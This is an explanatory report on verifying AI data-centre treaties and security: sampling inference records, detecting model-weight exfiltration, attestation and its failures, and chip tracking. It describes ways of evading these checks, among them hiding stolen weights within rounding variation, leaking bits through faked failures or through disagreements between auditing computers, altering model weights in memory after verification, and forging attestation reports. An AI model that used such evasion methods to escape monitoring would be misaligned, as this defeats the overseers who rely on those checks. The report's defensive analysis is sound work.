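If 0.1% of the records are violations, 2,995 checks give a chance of just over 95% of catching at least one. The total number of records hardly matters. Cankaya assumes that a data centre with 200,000 processors handles about 17 billion requests a day, and 3,000 checks are about as effective there as in a data centre that handles a million requests a day.

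| Share of records that are violations | Checks for a 95% chance of finding one |
|---|---|
| 1% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 |
| 0.01% | 29,956 |
| 0.0001% | about 3 million |

The formula assumes that a check always recognises a violation. If a check recognises one only half the time, the effective value of *f* is halved, and the number of checks needed rises from 2,995 to 5,990.

A clean sample can also miss many violations, since 0.1% of 17 billion daily requests is 17 million. But the chance of detecting continued cheating grows with each day of sampling. Suppose the verifier checks 3,000 records a day and the cheat limits violations to 0.001% of requests, or 170,000 a day. The chance of detection is only 3% on a single day, but 59% over a month and close to certain over a year.

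### Why one detection may be enough

A 5% chance of missing every violation would be unacceptable in much of cryptography, where a protocol has to withstand an attacker who will try anything. *Security Against Covert Adversaries* (Aumann and Lindell, 2010) studies parties who distrust one another but want to compute something together from their private data. It considers a covert adversary, which cheats only when it expects to get away with it, so the protocol only has to catch cheating with some fixed probability, called the deterrence factor. *Public Verifiability in the Covert Model (Almost) for Free* (2015) explains that protocols with this weaker guarantee can be much more efficient.

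Cankaya applies the idea to treaties. An attacker who doesn't mind being discovered can keep trying after failures, but a covert one is exposed the first time it fails. By the threshold from the inspection game, a 95% chance of detection deters any violation worth less than 19 times the penalty.

Detecting one violation can also expose many others. The verifier still holds hashes of the earlier traffic, so it can then challenge thousands more records from the same period to find out how far the cheating went.

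This reasoning assumes that a cheat is uncertain of getting away with it, but rehearsal can remove some of that uncertainty. Cankaya concedes that an attacker could build a replica of the verification system, test attacks in secret and use only those that work reliably. The replica might reveal a flaw that makes the auditing computers accept false records, and checking more records would not help against such a flaw. A replica would not, however, help the attacker predict which records the verifier will sample.

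Cankaya answers that the attacker would have to get through every layer of defence at once, on every attempt. This is reassuring only if the layers have different weaknesses. Three independent checks that each catch half of all attempts together catch 87.5% of them. But if the attacker has found one method that beats all three on the replica, three checks are no better than one.

Violations can also be rare and valuable. Cankaya considers the hardest case to be a prover that secretly uses an approved model for a forbidden purpose, which might take only a handful of requests. If one request in 17 billion is forbidden, 3,000 random checks have about one chance in 5.7 million of finding it. The verifier can improve the odds by concentrating on certain kinds of record, but it would be relying on labels that the prover wrote. A government that believes a single success would give it a decisive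 lead may also not mind being found out afterwards. In that case it is no longer a covert adversary, and the argument for deterrence does not apply to it.

Undeclared data centres are a more basic problem, because their records are not in the sample. Even if every check at the declared sites came back clean, the prover could be breaking the rules elsewhere. Cankaya and colleagues leave this problem outside their scheme. Good monitoring at declared sites could make it worse, because it makes hidden sites more attractive, much as chip-and-PIN did for remote card fraud.

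Sampling is reassuring mainly because large concentrations of computing power are difficult to conceal, as Cankaya notes in *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps*. It is therefore a more convincing check on huge training runs than on violations that need only a few servers.

### Ten false alarms a day

Cankaya expects an automated system to screen millions of workloads a day. If it makes a million checks a day and one in 100,000 wrongly flags a mismatch, it will raise ten false alarms a day, or 3,650 a year. If one of a day's million records is a real violation and the system catches it, only one of that day's eleven alarms is genuine.

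Besides cheating and defective chips, a mismatch could come from a cosmic ray that flipped a bit in memory or from software that misjudged an unusual case. A cheat can claim that its violation was one of the day's ten errors, and given how common errors are, that would usually be the most likely explanation. An honest operator faces an accusation every two or three hours and may decide that the agreement isn't worth it. Cankaya cites the mistaken intelligence about Iraqi weapons of mass destruction as a warning against escalating on ambiguous technical evidence.

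Ordinary hardware failures also make hidden messages harder to detect. Using failure rates from one of Meta's training runs, Cankaya and colleagues estimate that a cluster of 200,000 processors would suffer about 96 unexpected hardware failures a day. If an answer breaks off halfway, the cause may be one of these failures, or the prover may have chosen the stopping point to send a hidden message. They calculate that about 1,000 bits a day could leak this way, which is far too little for model weights but enough for a short message. They suggest watching for suspicious failure rates and, if necessary, adding fake failures to drown out the signal.

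An easy first response to an alarm is to repeat the check. If errors occur at random in the auditing computers, two in a row on the same record will happen once in ten billion checks, or once every 27 years at a million checks a day. Repetition doesn't help if a defective chip made the error in the original computation, because the hash has fixed the wrong result in the record. It also doesn't help if the auditing software makes the same error every time.

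Making fewer checks also reduces false alarms. At the same error rate, 3,000 checks a day would produce about eleven false alarms a year.

For the alarms that remain, Cankaya wants both sides to agree in advance on a procedure that increases disclosure and investigation in steps until each alarm is attributed to either technical error or malice. Tests before deployment would show which false alarms are typical and what causes them. Once the system is running, the response would depend on what went wrong. A prover that cannot produce the data behind a hash, or produces data that does not match, has failed the challenge outright. If the data matches but the rerun gives a different answer, investigators have to find out whether the prover described its computation falsely or something broke. If the auditing computers disagree among themselves, no result leaves the facility and the disagreement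 is investigated separately.

The verifier's computers could also be programmed to disagree, because each result withheld after a disagreement can signal one bit of information about the data inside. The two sides would therefore agree on how many faults to tolerate before they suspect a deliberate leak.

Cankaya does not define "investigation", which he regards as partly a political question. This is a serious gap, because a cheater who expects every investigation to end inconclusively has little to fear from detection.

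Cryptographers have faced a similar problem, because in the basic covert model a party that catches a cheat cannot prove it to anyone else. Asharov and Orlandi (2012), in *Calling Out Cheaters*, extended the model so that the honest party receives a certificate of the cheating. It can publish the certificate without revealing its own data, and a malicious party cannot forge one to frame an innocent party. They believe that the prospect of public humiliation or legal consequences would make even a small chance of detection enough to deter cheating.

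Signed hashes could play a similar role when the prover's data does not match its commitment, because the third party's computers can confirm the mismatch. But the mismatch can't show whether the prover destroyed the original record or lost it in a disk failure.

### What it would cost and what exists

The external links carry little traffic. Cankaya estimates that a unit of 256 processors, worth about $10 million, sends out less than one gigabit per second when it answers customers' questions. For 200,000 processors, that comes to about 600 gigabits per second. Even if actual traffic were a hundred times higher, the tap hardware would cost only about $885,000. By comparison, xAI's Colossus 1 data centre cost an estimated $9.3 billion.

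| Links | What a tap can observe | Estimated cost as a share of the data centre's |
|---|---|---|
| External links | Questions, answers and administrators' commands | Under 0.01% |
| Storage network | Datasets read, models loaded and checkpoints saved | About 0.3–0.5% |
| Optical links between accelerators | Partial results from training and use | About 0.2–1.5% |
| Copper links between accelerators | Partial results exchanged within a rack | No estimate |

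The verifier could probably hash all traffic on the storage network, but the links between accelerators carry so much data that it could only sample them. Copper links are even harder to monitor because a passive splitter works only on light. A copper tap would have to read the electrical signal and send it on, which would require help from the equipment makers and at least a year of preparation. Copper-connected groups of accelerators are also growing, so passive splitters would miss more of the internal traffic. In some of Google's systems, more than 9,000 processors form a single group, and a whole training run could finish without sending data through a tap placed between groups.

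Other parts of the scheme may cost more than the taps. Cankaya and colleagues estimate that a year's outgoing traffic from 100,000 processors could fill 1,260 petabytes of hard drives, at a cost of about €22.5 million. This is more than twenty times the price of the external taps for a data centre twice the size. The storage estimate is deliberately pessimistic because it assumes one token per packet and no compression. Neither the tap estimate nor the storage estimate includes the guards or the auditing facility.

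Zero-knowledge proofs, which let a prover show that it carried out a computation correctly without revealing the data, might eventually replace that facility. They are very slow. Cankaya cites a system that needs 803 seconds on one graphics processor to prove a single pass through a model with 13 billion parameters. But with sampling, this speed is enough. A hundred processors could produce nearly 11,000 proofs a day, and a day without a failed proof would rule out a violation rate above 0.028% with 95% confidence. Researchers still have to find a way to make these proofs reproduce the rounding errors of real AI chips.

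Most of the parts for the taps already exist. Deutsche Börse, the German stock exchange operator, uses 60 programmable devices to copy and timestamp trading traffic in Frankfurt, and researchers at Rice University have built an active warden from a programmable switch. But nobody has combined these parts into the proposed gateway. A software simulation by Cankaya and colleagues handled about 39 megabits per second, while a typical external link carries 100 gigabits per second, about 2,500 times as much. Cankaya adds that nobody has built an active warden in the hard-wired logic that a treaty would probably require. He has reproduced a small model's rounding behaviour exactly in software, which is a step towards reliable reruns. The system of splitters and cross-checks, on which both sides' trust would depend, has been designed but not built.

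### The same checks as a defence against theft

Operators have their own reason to rerun a sample of their traffic, which is to detect theft of model weights. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues, 2025) describes an intruder who has taken over a language model server. The server must be able to send answers to customers, so the intruder can hide pieces of the model's weights in the wording of those answers. An accomplice posing as a customer then collects them. A filter for strange text may find nothing, because the answers can read naturally.

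At each step, a language model assigns a probability to every possible next token, and a random number determines which one it picks. The server generates these random numbers from a starting value, the seed, so anyone with the model, the question and the seed can work out almost exactly what the answer should be. The defence uses a separate verification server to rerun a random selection of logged answers and look for tokens the model should not have chosen. Checking is several times more efficient than generating because the verification server can process a whole answer in one pass instead of token by token.

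The match is not perfect even on an honest server. Chips may add the same numbers in a different order from one run to the next, which changes the rounding. When two tokens are almost tied, this can change which one the model picks. An intruder who wants to avoid detection has to hide their message within this variation.

Rinberg and colleagues tested the method on four open models, using 500 prompts from real conversations. For one of them, Qwen3-30B-A3B, an unchecked token could carry about 17 bits of stolen data. The check reduced this by more than 99.5%, to under 0.1 bits per token, so a theft would take more than 200 times as long. They calculated this limit from the tokens the check would accept, and a real attacker would probably send less data per token.

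Whether a 200-fold slowdown is enough depends on how much the data centre sends out. With about a terabyte of traffic a day, stealing a one-terabyte model would take more than 200 days instead of one. Cankaya and colleagues apply nearly the same leakage rate to 200,000 processors, all working at full capacity under an attacker's control, and find that the attacker could steal a model of that size in under three days.

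The threat model gives the intruder complete control of the server and lets the accomplice choose the questions. But Rinberg and colleagues assume that the logs and the verification server are sound, that the intruder cannot predict which answers the operator will check, and that data has no other way out of the building. An intruder who can take over the main servers may well reach the verification server too, so Rinberg and colleagues suggest running it on separate hardware and software, perhaps almost entirely cut off from the network.

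False alarms are a problem here too. The paper's abstract gives a false-positive rate below 10⁻², while its main text gives 10⁻² per cent, a hundred times lower. Even at the lower rate, 250 honest answers of 200 tokens each would contain five wrongly flagged tokens on average. Rinberg and colleagues leave each operator to decide how to combine the flags and when to act. Their suggestions include logging suspicious tokens to look for patterns, regenerating a suspicious answer before releasing it, and slowing down customers or processors that produce too many suspicious tokens.

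*Anytime-valid detection of LLM weight exfiltration* (Ortega-Fernandez, Kowalczyk and Warr, 2026) found that, across four open models, between 41% and 87% of honest answers contained at least one mismatch. Nearly every series of 250 honest answers triggered a simple alarm set to go off at the first token that the 2025 method classed as dangerous, but an attack by an intruder who did not know the seed never did.

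Their own test combines weak evidence from many answers. It works like a gambler who bets at fair odds that the server is dishonest. In a simplified version, suppose that 10% of honest answers contain a certain kind of mismatch. The gambler starts with 1 point, multiplies it by 5.5 after an answer with such a mismatch and halves it after an answer without one. On an honest server the average multiplier is

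0.1 × 5.5 + 0.9 × 0.5 = 1,

so the gambler gains nothing on average, and the chance of ever reaching 200 points is at most 1 in 200, however long the monitoring lasts. If an intruder raises the share of such answers to one half, the score typically passes 200 after ten or eleven answers.

The actual test also allows for errors in measuring the honest rate, which brings the maximum chance of a false alarm to 1%. This guarantee holds only while the mix of questions and the server's set-up match those used in calibration. In 1,000 simulated series for each model, the test always detected the intruder who lacked the seed, after a median of 6 to 14 answers depending on the model, and it never raised an alarm about an honest server.

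An intruder who knows the seed can make its changes look more like rounding errors. At the higher leakage rates, the test reliably caught this intruder on two of the models. On Qwen3-30B-A3B, it caught none of the attacks within 250 answers, even at the highest rate tried, about 0.03 bits per token. At that rate, leaking a terabyte of weights would take about 260 trillion tokens, but leaking a 256-bit encryption key would take only about 8,400. Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues acknowledge that their test does not prevent the theft of small secrets.

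The most direct remedy is to reduce the variation between honest runs. Cankaya and colleagues note that the Chinese developer DeepSeek has published software that makes its models' arithmetic exactly reproducible, reportedly with little loss of speed. If reruns matched to the last bit, an intruder would lose most of the variation that could hide its activity, and the verifier would have far fewer mismatches to explain. The operator would have to record details such as how many requests each processor handled at once, and a defective chip could still cause a false alarm.

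## Attestation: hardware that reports what it is running

A verifier that reruns a sample of answers can detect tampering only after the server has handled the data. A hospital sending patient records to someone else's data centre wants to know beforehand which machine will receive them and what software it is running. Attestation provides this evidence in a report that the machine signs. The report's value depends on how well the chip protects the signing key.

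### From the factory to the released key

Many AI data centres use NVIDIA's Blackwell graphics processors as accelerators. NVIDIA fuses a private signing key into the silicon at manufacture and never exposes it to software, firmware or the host computer. NVIDIA also vouches for the matching public key, so anyone who receives a signed report can check that it came from a genuine chip.

When the machine starts, a small piece of built-in code computes a hash of the firmware that will run next, stores the hash, and only then hands over control. The firmware does the same for the program after it, and the process can continue into the operating system and applications. Ruiloba Portilla (2025), in *Hardware-Enabled Verifiability Standards in the Age of AI*, calls the starting point the root of trust because everyone has to trust it without a check, and advises designers to keep it as small and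 simple as possible. Building the root into hardware makes it hard to tamper with but also hard to patch.

Engineers call these hashes measurements. A security chip typically combines them into a running value:

new value = hash(old value, new measurement)

Later software can add to this value but cannot undo earlier additions. Malicious firmware therefore cannot erase its own measurement, which the previous program recorded before the firmware ran.

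To request a report, the verifier sends the machine a random number, and the chip signs that number together with the measurements. The random number prevents the operator from replaying a report made before any tampering. The verifier then checks the signature and compares the measurements with reference values, which are hashes of the versions that hardware makers and software developers endorse. Intel offers this comparison as a service that can handle up to eight NVIDIA processors per request.

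The customer encrypts its data or model weights before sending them and, as the last step, releases the decryption key only to a machine whose report matches. SiliconANGLE's *Fortanix and Nvidia team up to enable confidential AI* (2025) describes a commercial product in which a hardware security module, a device built to guard keys, controls this release. A machine with altered firmware may still start, but it can't decrypt what it receives.

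Secure boot is a simpler protection than attestation. It stops a machine from starting software that the manufacturer hasn't signed. Ruiloba Portilla points out that it requires only a public key that nobody can overwrite, with no secret on the device. Attestation needs a private key inside the chip, and anyone who extracts that key can forge reports.

Confidential computing combines attestation with encryption of the memory a program is using, so that even the data centre's administrators cannot read a customer's data. *NVIDIA GPU Confidential Computing Demystified* (2025) explains that NVIDIA's version relies on a protected virtual machine on the main processor, which comes from a company such as Intel or AMD. The customer therefore has to trust two manufacturers' hardware. The protection slows models only slightly, at least in NVIDIA's own benchmarks, where they reached up to 98% of their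 normal performance.

### What a valid report leaves open

A valid report shows that a genuine chip started with particular code, but that code may still be unsafe. If a developer releases firmware with an undiscovered flaw, the flawed firmware will match its reference value. Similarly, if an attacker plants a backdoor in a model during training, the developer hashes weights that already contain it, and a later match confirms only that the customer received those weights unchanged.

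The protection also covers only part of a model's life cycle. In a paper on confidential computing for running models, Anthropic considers the secrecy of a model only while it is answering questions. It gives insecure backups of the weights as an example of what is out of scope, and an attacker who cannot read the weights in a processor may try those backups instead.

Reference values need constant upkeep, because every legitimate update changes a hash. A data centre with 10,000 servers, each with 20 measured components that are each updated four times a year, would have 800,000 changes a year. If the operator's list of reference values were wrong for one change in a thousand, the operator would get 800 false alarms a year, or more than two a day. It could avoid many of them by continuing to accept old versions, but an attacker could then reinstall a version with a known flaw.

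Reports also go out of date, since a server may attest when it starts and then run for a month. If the report covers only start-up measurements, requesting a new signature every hour will not reveal later changes, because the chip will sign the same values again. To detect those changes, a component that the attacker does not control must measure the running system.

### Verifiability as a security property

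Aarne (2025), in *Hardware-Enabled Verifiability as a Data Center Security Property*, argues that data centres should aim to be verifiable as well as secure, meaning that an operator or user should be able to make claims about the centre's configuration and operation that outsiders can check. Attestation and confidential computing already make such claims possible for individual devices. Aarne would extend them to the whole data centre and add access controls and tamper-evident cameras that outsiders can verify. Ideally, an operator could prove facts about a model's general architecture without revealing its weights.

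Attestation is appealing largely because the same mechanism serves several parties. Operators can use it to find tampered components. Customers can use it to confirm that they are getting the model they are paying for, which Ruiloba Portilla notes they currently have no cryptographic way to do. A developer could prove to a regulator that it always meets security requirements, not just on the day of an audit. Aarne thinks governments might eventually use the same tools to check that a model abroad is running with agreed safeguards. Since customers already want some of this technology, the parties to a treaty would not have to fund all of its development.

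The inspection game partly supports Aarne's argument, because cheaper checks lower the violation rate in the mixed equilibrium. If an automated check costs a hundredth as much as a visit and detects a violation equally well, the rate falls to a hundredth of its former level. This applies only to violations that change the measured code, because an operator that runs approved software for a forbidden purpose will pass the check.

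Aarne says the technology needs more research and, above all, precise standards, because governments cannot mandate or negotiate over something nobody has specified. There has been some progress since. Kovacs (2026) reports in *Linux Foundation to Govern TRACE, an Open Standard for AI Runtime Attestation* that AMD, Intel, Microsoft and two other organisations developed a standard for evidence about running AI agents and handed it to the Linux Foundation in August 2026. TRACE covers software, so cameras and doors will need separate standards.

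### A model altered after the checks

In October 2026, the security company Eclypsium demonstrated an attack on a server that had already passed its checks. Eclypsium's *Building Trusted AI Infrastructure* (2026) describes the demonstration as joint work with NVIDIA. The attack assumes that the intruder already controls a component with high privileges on the machine. International Business Times' *Hackers may be able to alter AI model infrastructure* (2026) quotes the central finding that such a component can change a model in memory after the normal verification has finished. The file on disk and its hash remain correct, but the server is running a different model.

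*AI硬體漏洞恐操控聊天機器人 報告示警危險回覆影響國安* (何, 2026), a Taiwanese news report, says that researchers remotely changed a model's weights so that it gave a higher probability of a Chinese invasion of Taiwan. It also says that an altered model advised a patient with chest pain to stay at home. An attack of this kind took less than a minute, and users saw no sign of it. Eclypsium believes it would also work on other manufacturers' hardware.

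Both are cases of subversion rather than sabotage. Osborne (2026), in *AI's hidden attack surface*, describes a University of Toronto experiment in which flipping a single bit in a graphics processor's memory cut a model's accuracy from 80% to 0.1%. Almost any performance test would reveal that drop, but a model that gives bad advice only about chest pain could keep its usual score.

The assumption about privileged access is plausible. Geller (2026), in *Hackers could poison AI models by tampering with core infrastructure*, reports that the easiest target is the host machine, including its operating system and graphics drivers. Attackers could also get in through the management controllers. NVIDIA's *Analyzing Baseboard Management Controllers to Secure Data Center Infrastructure* describes how the company's own researchers found 18 vulnerabilities in the firmware of such controllers and wrote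 nine working exploits. The demonstration does not show how often real attackers obtain this access.

Eclypsium has a commercial interest in the result because it sells monitoring for this layer of hardware and firmware. It had also joined an NVIDIA programme for start-ups less than a year earlier (Eclypsium, 2025). Two independent hardware security experts endorsed the findings, according to 何, so there is little reason to doubt that the attack works. The commercial interest is more reason for caution about the suggestion that existing defences are inadequate. An NVIDIA spokesperson replied that the industry already knew of such scenarios and that strong memory protections block them.

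Several checks could have caught the change, depending on how the intruder got in. Attestation at start-up would reveal altered firmware or an altered operating system if the change came before the measurement. It would not detect an intruder who broke in after the system had started correctly. In that case, confidential computing would be more useful because it keeps the host from writing to the graphics processor's protected memory. This is consistent with NVIDIA's reply, but the protection helps only customers who have turned it on.

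Attestation also does not help when malicious code arrives inside the protected area along with the model. Stojaczyk and Tinoco (2026), in *Hands Off*, ran such an attack in their laboratory, where a malicious Python module rewrote a model's weights in the graphics processor's memory. Security tools that watch the main processor miss this change. The researchers, who are also selling a product, have a sensor that traces each operation on the graphics processor back to the code that requested it, and they are working on detecting the changed weights directly.

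The most direct check is to hash the weights in memory periodically and compare the result with the developer's hash. This works because the weights should not change while a model is answering questions. The model's instructions and conversation record change constantly, so they have no fixed hash to compare against, and an attacker could tamper with them instead.

Rerunning a sample of answers on a separate server with clean weights would catch either kind of tampering. But if the tampering affects only one answer in 10,000, the operator would need about 30,000 random checks. It could reduce that number by concentrating on the subjects an attacker would find most valuable.

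### Forged reports

An attacker with physical access to a server may be able to steal the key that signs its attestation reports without altering the model. In October 2025, researchers at Georgia Tech, Purdue University and the company Synkhronix published TEE.fail, an attack on the trusted execution environments that confidential computing creates. They put a probe between a server's memory and its main board and recorded the encrypted traffic. On the Intel and AMD servers they attacked, the same data at the same address always produced the same encrypted text. They used these repetitions to recover secret keys, including attestation signing keys. They could then make work on an unprotected NVIDIA processor look protected.

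The TEE.fail equipment cost less than $1,000, but the attacker also needs administrator-level control of the server's software. A few weeks earlier, a team including researchers from KU Leuven and the University of Birmingham had presented Battering RAM, a device that costs about $50 and defeats similar protections on servers with an older type of memory.

Intel and AMD answered that they do not promise protection against physical attacks of this kind, and AMD said it planned no fix. That answer is reasonable for an operator worried about remote hackers, since its own guards and locks keep strangers away from the memory, but it is much less reassuring when the operator is the one under suspicion.

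| Who relies on the report | Whom they mainly suspect | Does the suspect have the machine? |
|---|---|---|
| The operator | Outside hackers | Usually not |
| A customer | The operator or its staff | Yes |
| A regulator or rival state | The operator | Yes |

This weakens Aarne's case for a shared mechanism, because outside overseers need protection against the attack that manufacturers exclude from their threat models. TEE.fail shows that the cameras and access controls in his proposal are essential, because the signature proves little to a regulator without evidence that nobody has opened the server.

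A forged report can also leave a customer worse off than no report. Suppose a customer would gain $2 million by processing its data in an outside data centre but lose $100 million if someone stole the data. The customer thinks 10% of machines are compromised. Without attestation, the expected loss from theft is $10 million, so the customer keeps its data in-house.

Now suppose that every sound machine passes attestation and a compromised one passes with probability *s*. The chance that a machine which has passed is compromised is

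0.1*s* / (0.1*s* + 0.9).

If the customer believes that *s* is 1%, this chance is about 0.11%. The expected loss from theft is then about $110,000, less than the $2 million gain, so the customer sends its data. If *s* is really 50%, the chance is about 5.3%, and the customer loses about $3.3 million on average, net of the gain. Whenever *s* is really above about 18%, relying on attestation leaves the customer worse off on average than keeping its data at home.

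A customer who knew the true value of *s* would not make this mistake. But *s* can jump overnight when someone publishes a cheap attack, while the customer's automatic rules for releasing keys stay the same. Ruiloba Portilla notes that manufacturers cannot patch hardware flaws after the chips leave the factory. They may be able to revoke a stolen key, but only if they find out about the theft.

If regulators stop inspecting machines with valid reports, an operator that can forge reports keeps the whole gain from every violation. Regulators therefore have to continue some random visits, and inspectors should use them to look for physical tampering, which the reports cannot reveal.

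### Where an exported chip is

The United States restricts exports of advanced AI chips to China, and smugglers evade the restrictions by routing chips through other countries. The Chip Security Act, a bill introduced in Congress in May 2025, would require exported chips to have a mechanism for checking whether they have been diverted.

The act is close to becoming law. Techkoll's *Förslag till amerikansk försvarslag innehåller tre lagar om chipexport till Kina* (2026) reports that the annual defence bill, whose negotiated text came out on 8 December 2026, includes the act and was due to go to the House Rules Committee the next day, then to final votes in both chambers. AIAIAI.FYI's *House defense bill adds AI Overwatch, Chip Security and Match Acts* (2026) cites Bloomberg reporting that Congress was on track to pass it within days with bipartisan support.

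The bill does not specify the mechanism. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) lists facility inspections, company attestations and location signals from the chips as possibilities. A company's attestation is presumably a written assurance, which is much weaker evidence than a chip's signed report. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, points out that the version a House committee passed in March 2026 requires only one mechanism, chosen by the Commerce Department. That version also describes on-site audits as "periodic". Rehman, who has no legal background, worries that this would allow predictable visits, so a site could move incriminating items elsewhere beforehand. The inspection game supports her objection, because an inspector who always comes on the same date deters violations only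 around that date.

Attestation can provide a location signal because the speed of light limits how far away a chip can be for a given delay. A server in a known place sends the chip a random number, the chip signs it and returns it, and the server measures the delay. Light travels about 200 kilometres per millisecond in optical fibre and 300 in a vacuum, which is the upper limit for any signal. If the round trip takes 10 milliseconds, the chip can't be more than 1,500 kilometres away, whatever the route. Shenzhen is about 2,600 kilometres from Singapore, so a round trip between a server in Singapore and a chip in Shenzhen would take at least 17 milliseconds.

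A quick reply therefore rules out distant locations. Network congestion can also delay replies, so a slow one is weak evidence that the chip is far away. Relaying the signal through another computer adds delay, so it can't make a distant chip seem closer. But a smuggler who has extracted the chip's key can place a computer near the server and answer on the chip's behalf, so the method depends on keeping the key secure.

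Many chips will also fail to respond for innocent reasons. If smugglers have diverted and disconnected 100 of 100,000 exported chips, and 2% of the rest are offline on a given day, about 2,100 chips will not respond, and only one in 21 of those will be smuggled. A missing response is therefore far too weak to support an accusation, but it is very useful for choosing where to inspect. An inspector who picks chips at random will find a smuggled one about once in a thousand attempts, so checking the unresponsive chips is almost 50 times as productive.

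Supporters of the act mainly want it to counter smuggling. Ruiloba Portilla adds that importers may find it easier to buy more chips if they can prove where their chips are and how they use them. The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which NVIDIA belongs, called the requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible" in March 2026. But Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman and cosponsor of the act, said in November that NVIDIA's representatives had privately told him they could implement them. According to Newsroom America, the representatives never put this in writing, and NVIDIA did not respond to requests for confirmation. If Foster's account is right, the remaining dispute is about whether tracking is safe and worth its cost.

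### Reporting and remote shut-off

NVIDIA's public objection is about security. In August 2025, its chief security officer, David Reber, argued that built-in backdoors and kill switches would give hackers and hostile states a ready-made vulnerability. He cited the Clipper chip, an encryption device that the US government promoted in the 1990s. The chip had built-in access for law enforcement, and researchers soon found flaws in it.

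This argument is much stronger against remote shut-off than against reporting. A chip reports its location using its own key, so an attacker who steals the key can misrepresent the location of only that chip. A shut-off mechanism has to accept outside commands, and a single stolen command key might work on every chip. At an assumed rental price of $3 per chip per hour, stopping 100,000 chips for a week would cost about $50 million. The options that Newsroom America lists for the Chip Security Act locate chips but do not disable them.

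Reporting carries risks too. It adds code and a network connection that an attacker might exploit, and a central database of locations would show where the world's AI data centres are. Some secure sites deliberately have no outside connection, so they could not respond. Designers can limit these dangers, for example by making the function send only a signed reply and accept no commands.

Some proposals go further than reporting. Ruiloba Portilla describes chips that would block any workload that breaks the rules, even in an undeclared data centre. Such chips would address the problem of hidden sites, which reporting from declared sites cannot solve. He notes that making them tamper-proof is a major technical challenge, and that whoever sets the rules could abuse their power over other people's computers.

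Buyers may suspect that a chip built to report what it is running also has hidden functions. On 31 July 2025, China's internet regulator summoned NVIDIA to explain suspected backdoors in the H20, a chip the company had designed for the Chinese market. The regulator cited American calls for tracking in exported chips and claims that tracking and remote shut-off technology was already mature. It published no evidence of a backdoor, and NVIDIA denied that there was one. A buyer cannot easily rule out a backdoor by examining the chip, which is why Cankaya and colleagues designed their network taps so that neither side has to trust the other's chips.

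Bloomberg reported the following month that Chinese authorities were urging companies to avoid the H20, especially for government work. China also wants to promote its own chips, so security may not have been the main reason. If tracking does drive buyers towards chips that send no reports, the United States will know more about the chips it exports, but those chips will make up a smaller share of the world's computing power.

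## When inspection tools become routes of attack

A buyer who suspects hidden functions in a reporting chip fears that the chip could be used against them, as other inspection tools already have been. These tools have to read files, traffic or settings that most software cannot reach, so whoever takes over a tool gets the same access. Thousands of organisations may run the same product, but few inspect it, partly because its normal behaviour, such as opening every file and sending reports to a remote server, looks much like an intruder's.

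### Weighing the tool against the risk it removes

Suppose a data centre has a 10% chance of a breach each year and an inspection tool would cut this to 7%. The tool also adds a chance *t* that attackers get in through the tool itself. If the two kinds of breach are independent, the total chance of a breach is

1 − 0.93 × (1 − *t*).

When *t* is 2%, the total is 8.9%, so the tool makes the data centre safer. When *t* is 5%, the total is 11.7%, and the data centre would be safer without the tool. The break-even value of *t* is about 3.2%.

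A breach through the tool may also do more damage than an ordinary one, because the tool can reach more of the system. If such a breach does three times as much damage, the tool reduces the expected loss only when *t* is below 1%.

This calculation treats each customer separately, but one flaw in a popular tool can expose all its customers in the same week. Take 1,000 data centres, each with a *t* of 2%. If attackers have to break into each copy of the tool separately, the group suffers about 89 breaches a year, down from 100. If attackers instead compromise the supplier once in 50 years and get into all 1,000 data centres at once, the average is still about 89 a year, but most years have about 70 breaches and the year of the compromise has 1,000.

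The bad year matters because specialists can handle only so many breaches. Suppose they can handle 200 a year at $1 million each, and every breach beyond that costs $3 million. Without the tool, the group loses $100 million a year. With the tool and separate break-ins, it loses $89 million. With a shared supplier, it loses $70 million in most years and $2.6 billion in the bad one, for an average of about $121 million. Each customer's chance of a breach is 8.9% whether the break-ins are separate or come through a shared supplier, so a customer that considers only its own risk would buy the shared supplier's tool even though it makes the group worse off.

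A popular tool is also a more rewarding target, so *t* tends to rise with the number of customers. If breaking into the supplier costs $5 million and each customer is worth $50,000 to the attacker, the attack is profitable once the supplier has more than 100 customers.

### Opening encrypted web traffic

HTTPS encrypts the traffic between a browser and a website. The browser first checks the site's certificate, a signed document that ties the site's name to its encryption key. Companies that want to scan this traffic for malware or leaked documents place an interception product between their staff and the internet. The product decrypts the traffic, inspects it and opens a second encrypted connection to the real site. Administrators install the product's certificate on every computer to prevent browser warnings.

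When a company uses a product to inspect HTTPS traffic, the browser can verify only its connection to that product. The browser has to rely on the product to check the real site, as the US government alert *HTTPS Interception Weakens TLS Security* (US-CERT) points out. If the product does this badly, an attacker can impersonate a bank to everyone in the company.

Websites can detect interception because each browser opens an encrypted connection in a distinctive way. If a connection is labelled as coming from Firefox but offers encryption methods that Firefox has never supported, another program has probably opened it. *The Security Impact of HTTPS Interception* (Durumeric, Ma et al., 2017) applied this test to nearly eight billion connections at three services, then graded the security of each intercepted connection and compared it with what the browser would have achieved alone.

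| Service | Connections intercepted | Of these, weaker | Of these, severely broken | Of these, stronger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Firefox update servers | 4.0% | 65.7% | 36.8% | 0% |
| E-commerce sites | 6.2% | 26.5% | 17.7% | 4.1% |
| Cloudflare (US traffic) | 10.9% | 45.3% | 16.0% | 14.0% |

A severely broken connection is one that an attacker on the route could intercept and decrypt. The paper's introduction gives higher shares of weakened connections (97%, 32% and 54%) than the detailed results used here. The improvements came mostly from products that protected outdated browsers.

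Corporate network devices did worst. At the e-commerce sites, 58.1% of the connections that passed through one were severely broken. Durumeric and colleagues tested twelve such devices, and eleven had default settings that exposed connections to known attacks. Some were also very hard to configure. One manufacturer let administrators choose the permitted encryption methods by typing into an undocumented text box.

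The study measured how exposed the connections were, not how many attacks occurred or how much malware the products stopped. It therefore gives a good idea of the risks of interception but can't show whether companies gained or lost overall.

Later tests found similar faults. Waked, Mannan and Youssef (2018), in *The Sorry State of TLS Security in Enterprise Interception Appliances*, examined thirteen network devices between July 2017 and March 2018. By default, four did not check websites' certificates, and one of these still did not after the researchers turned the check on. Three came with a signing key that was the same in every copy of the product. An attacker could install the product, extract the key and use it to impersonate websites to other customers.

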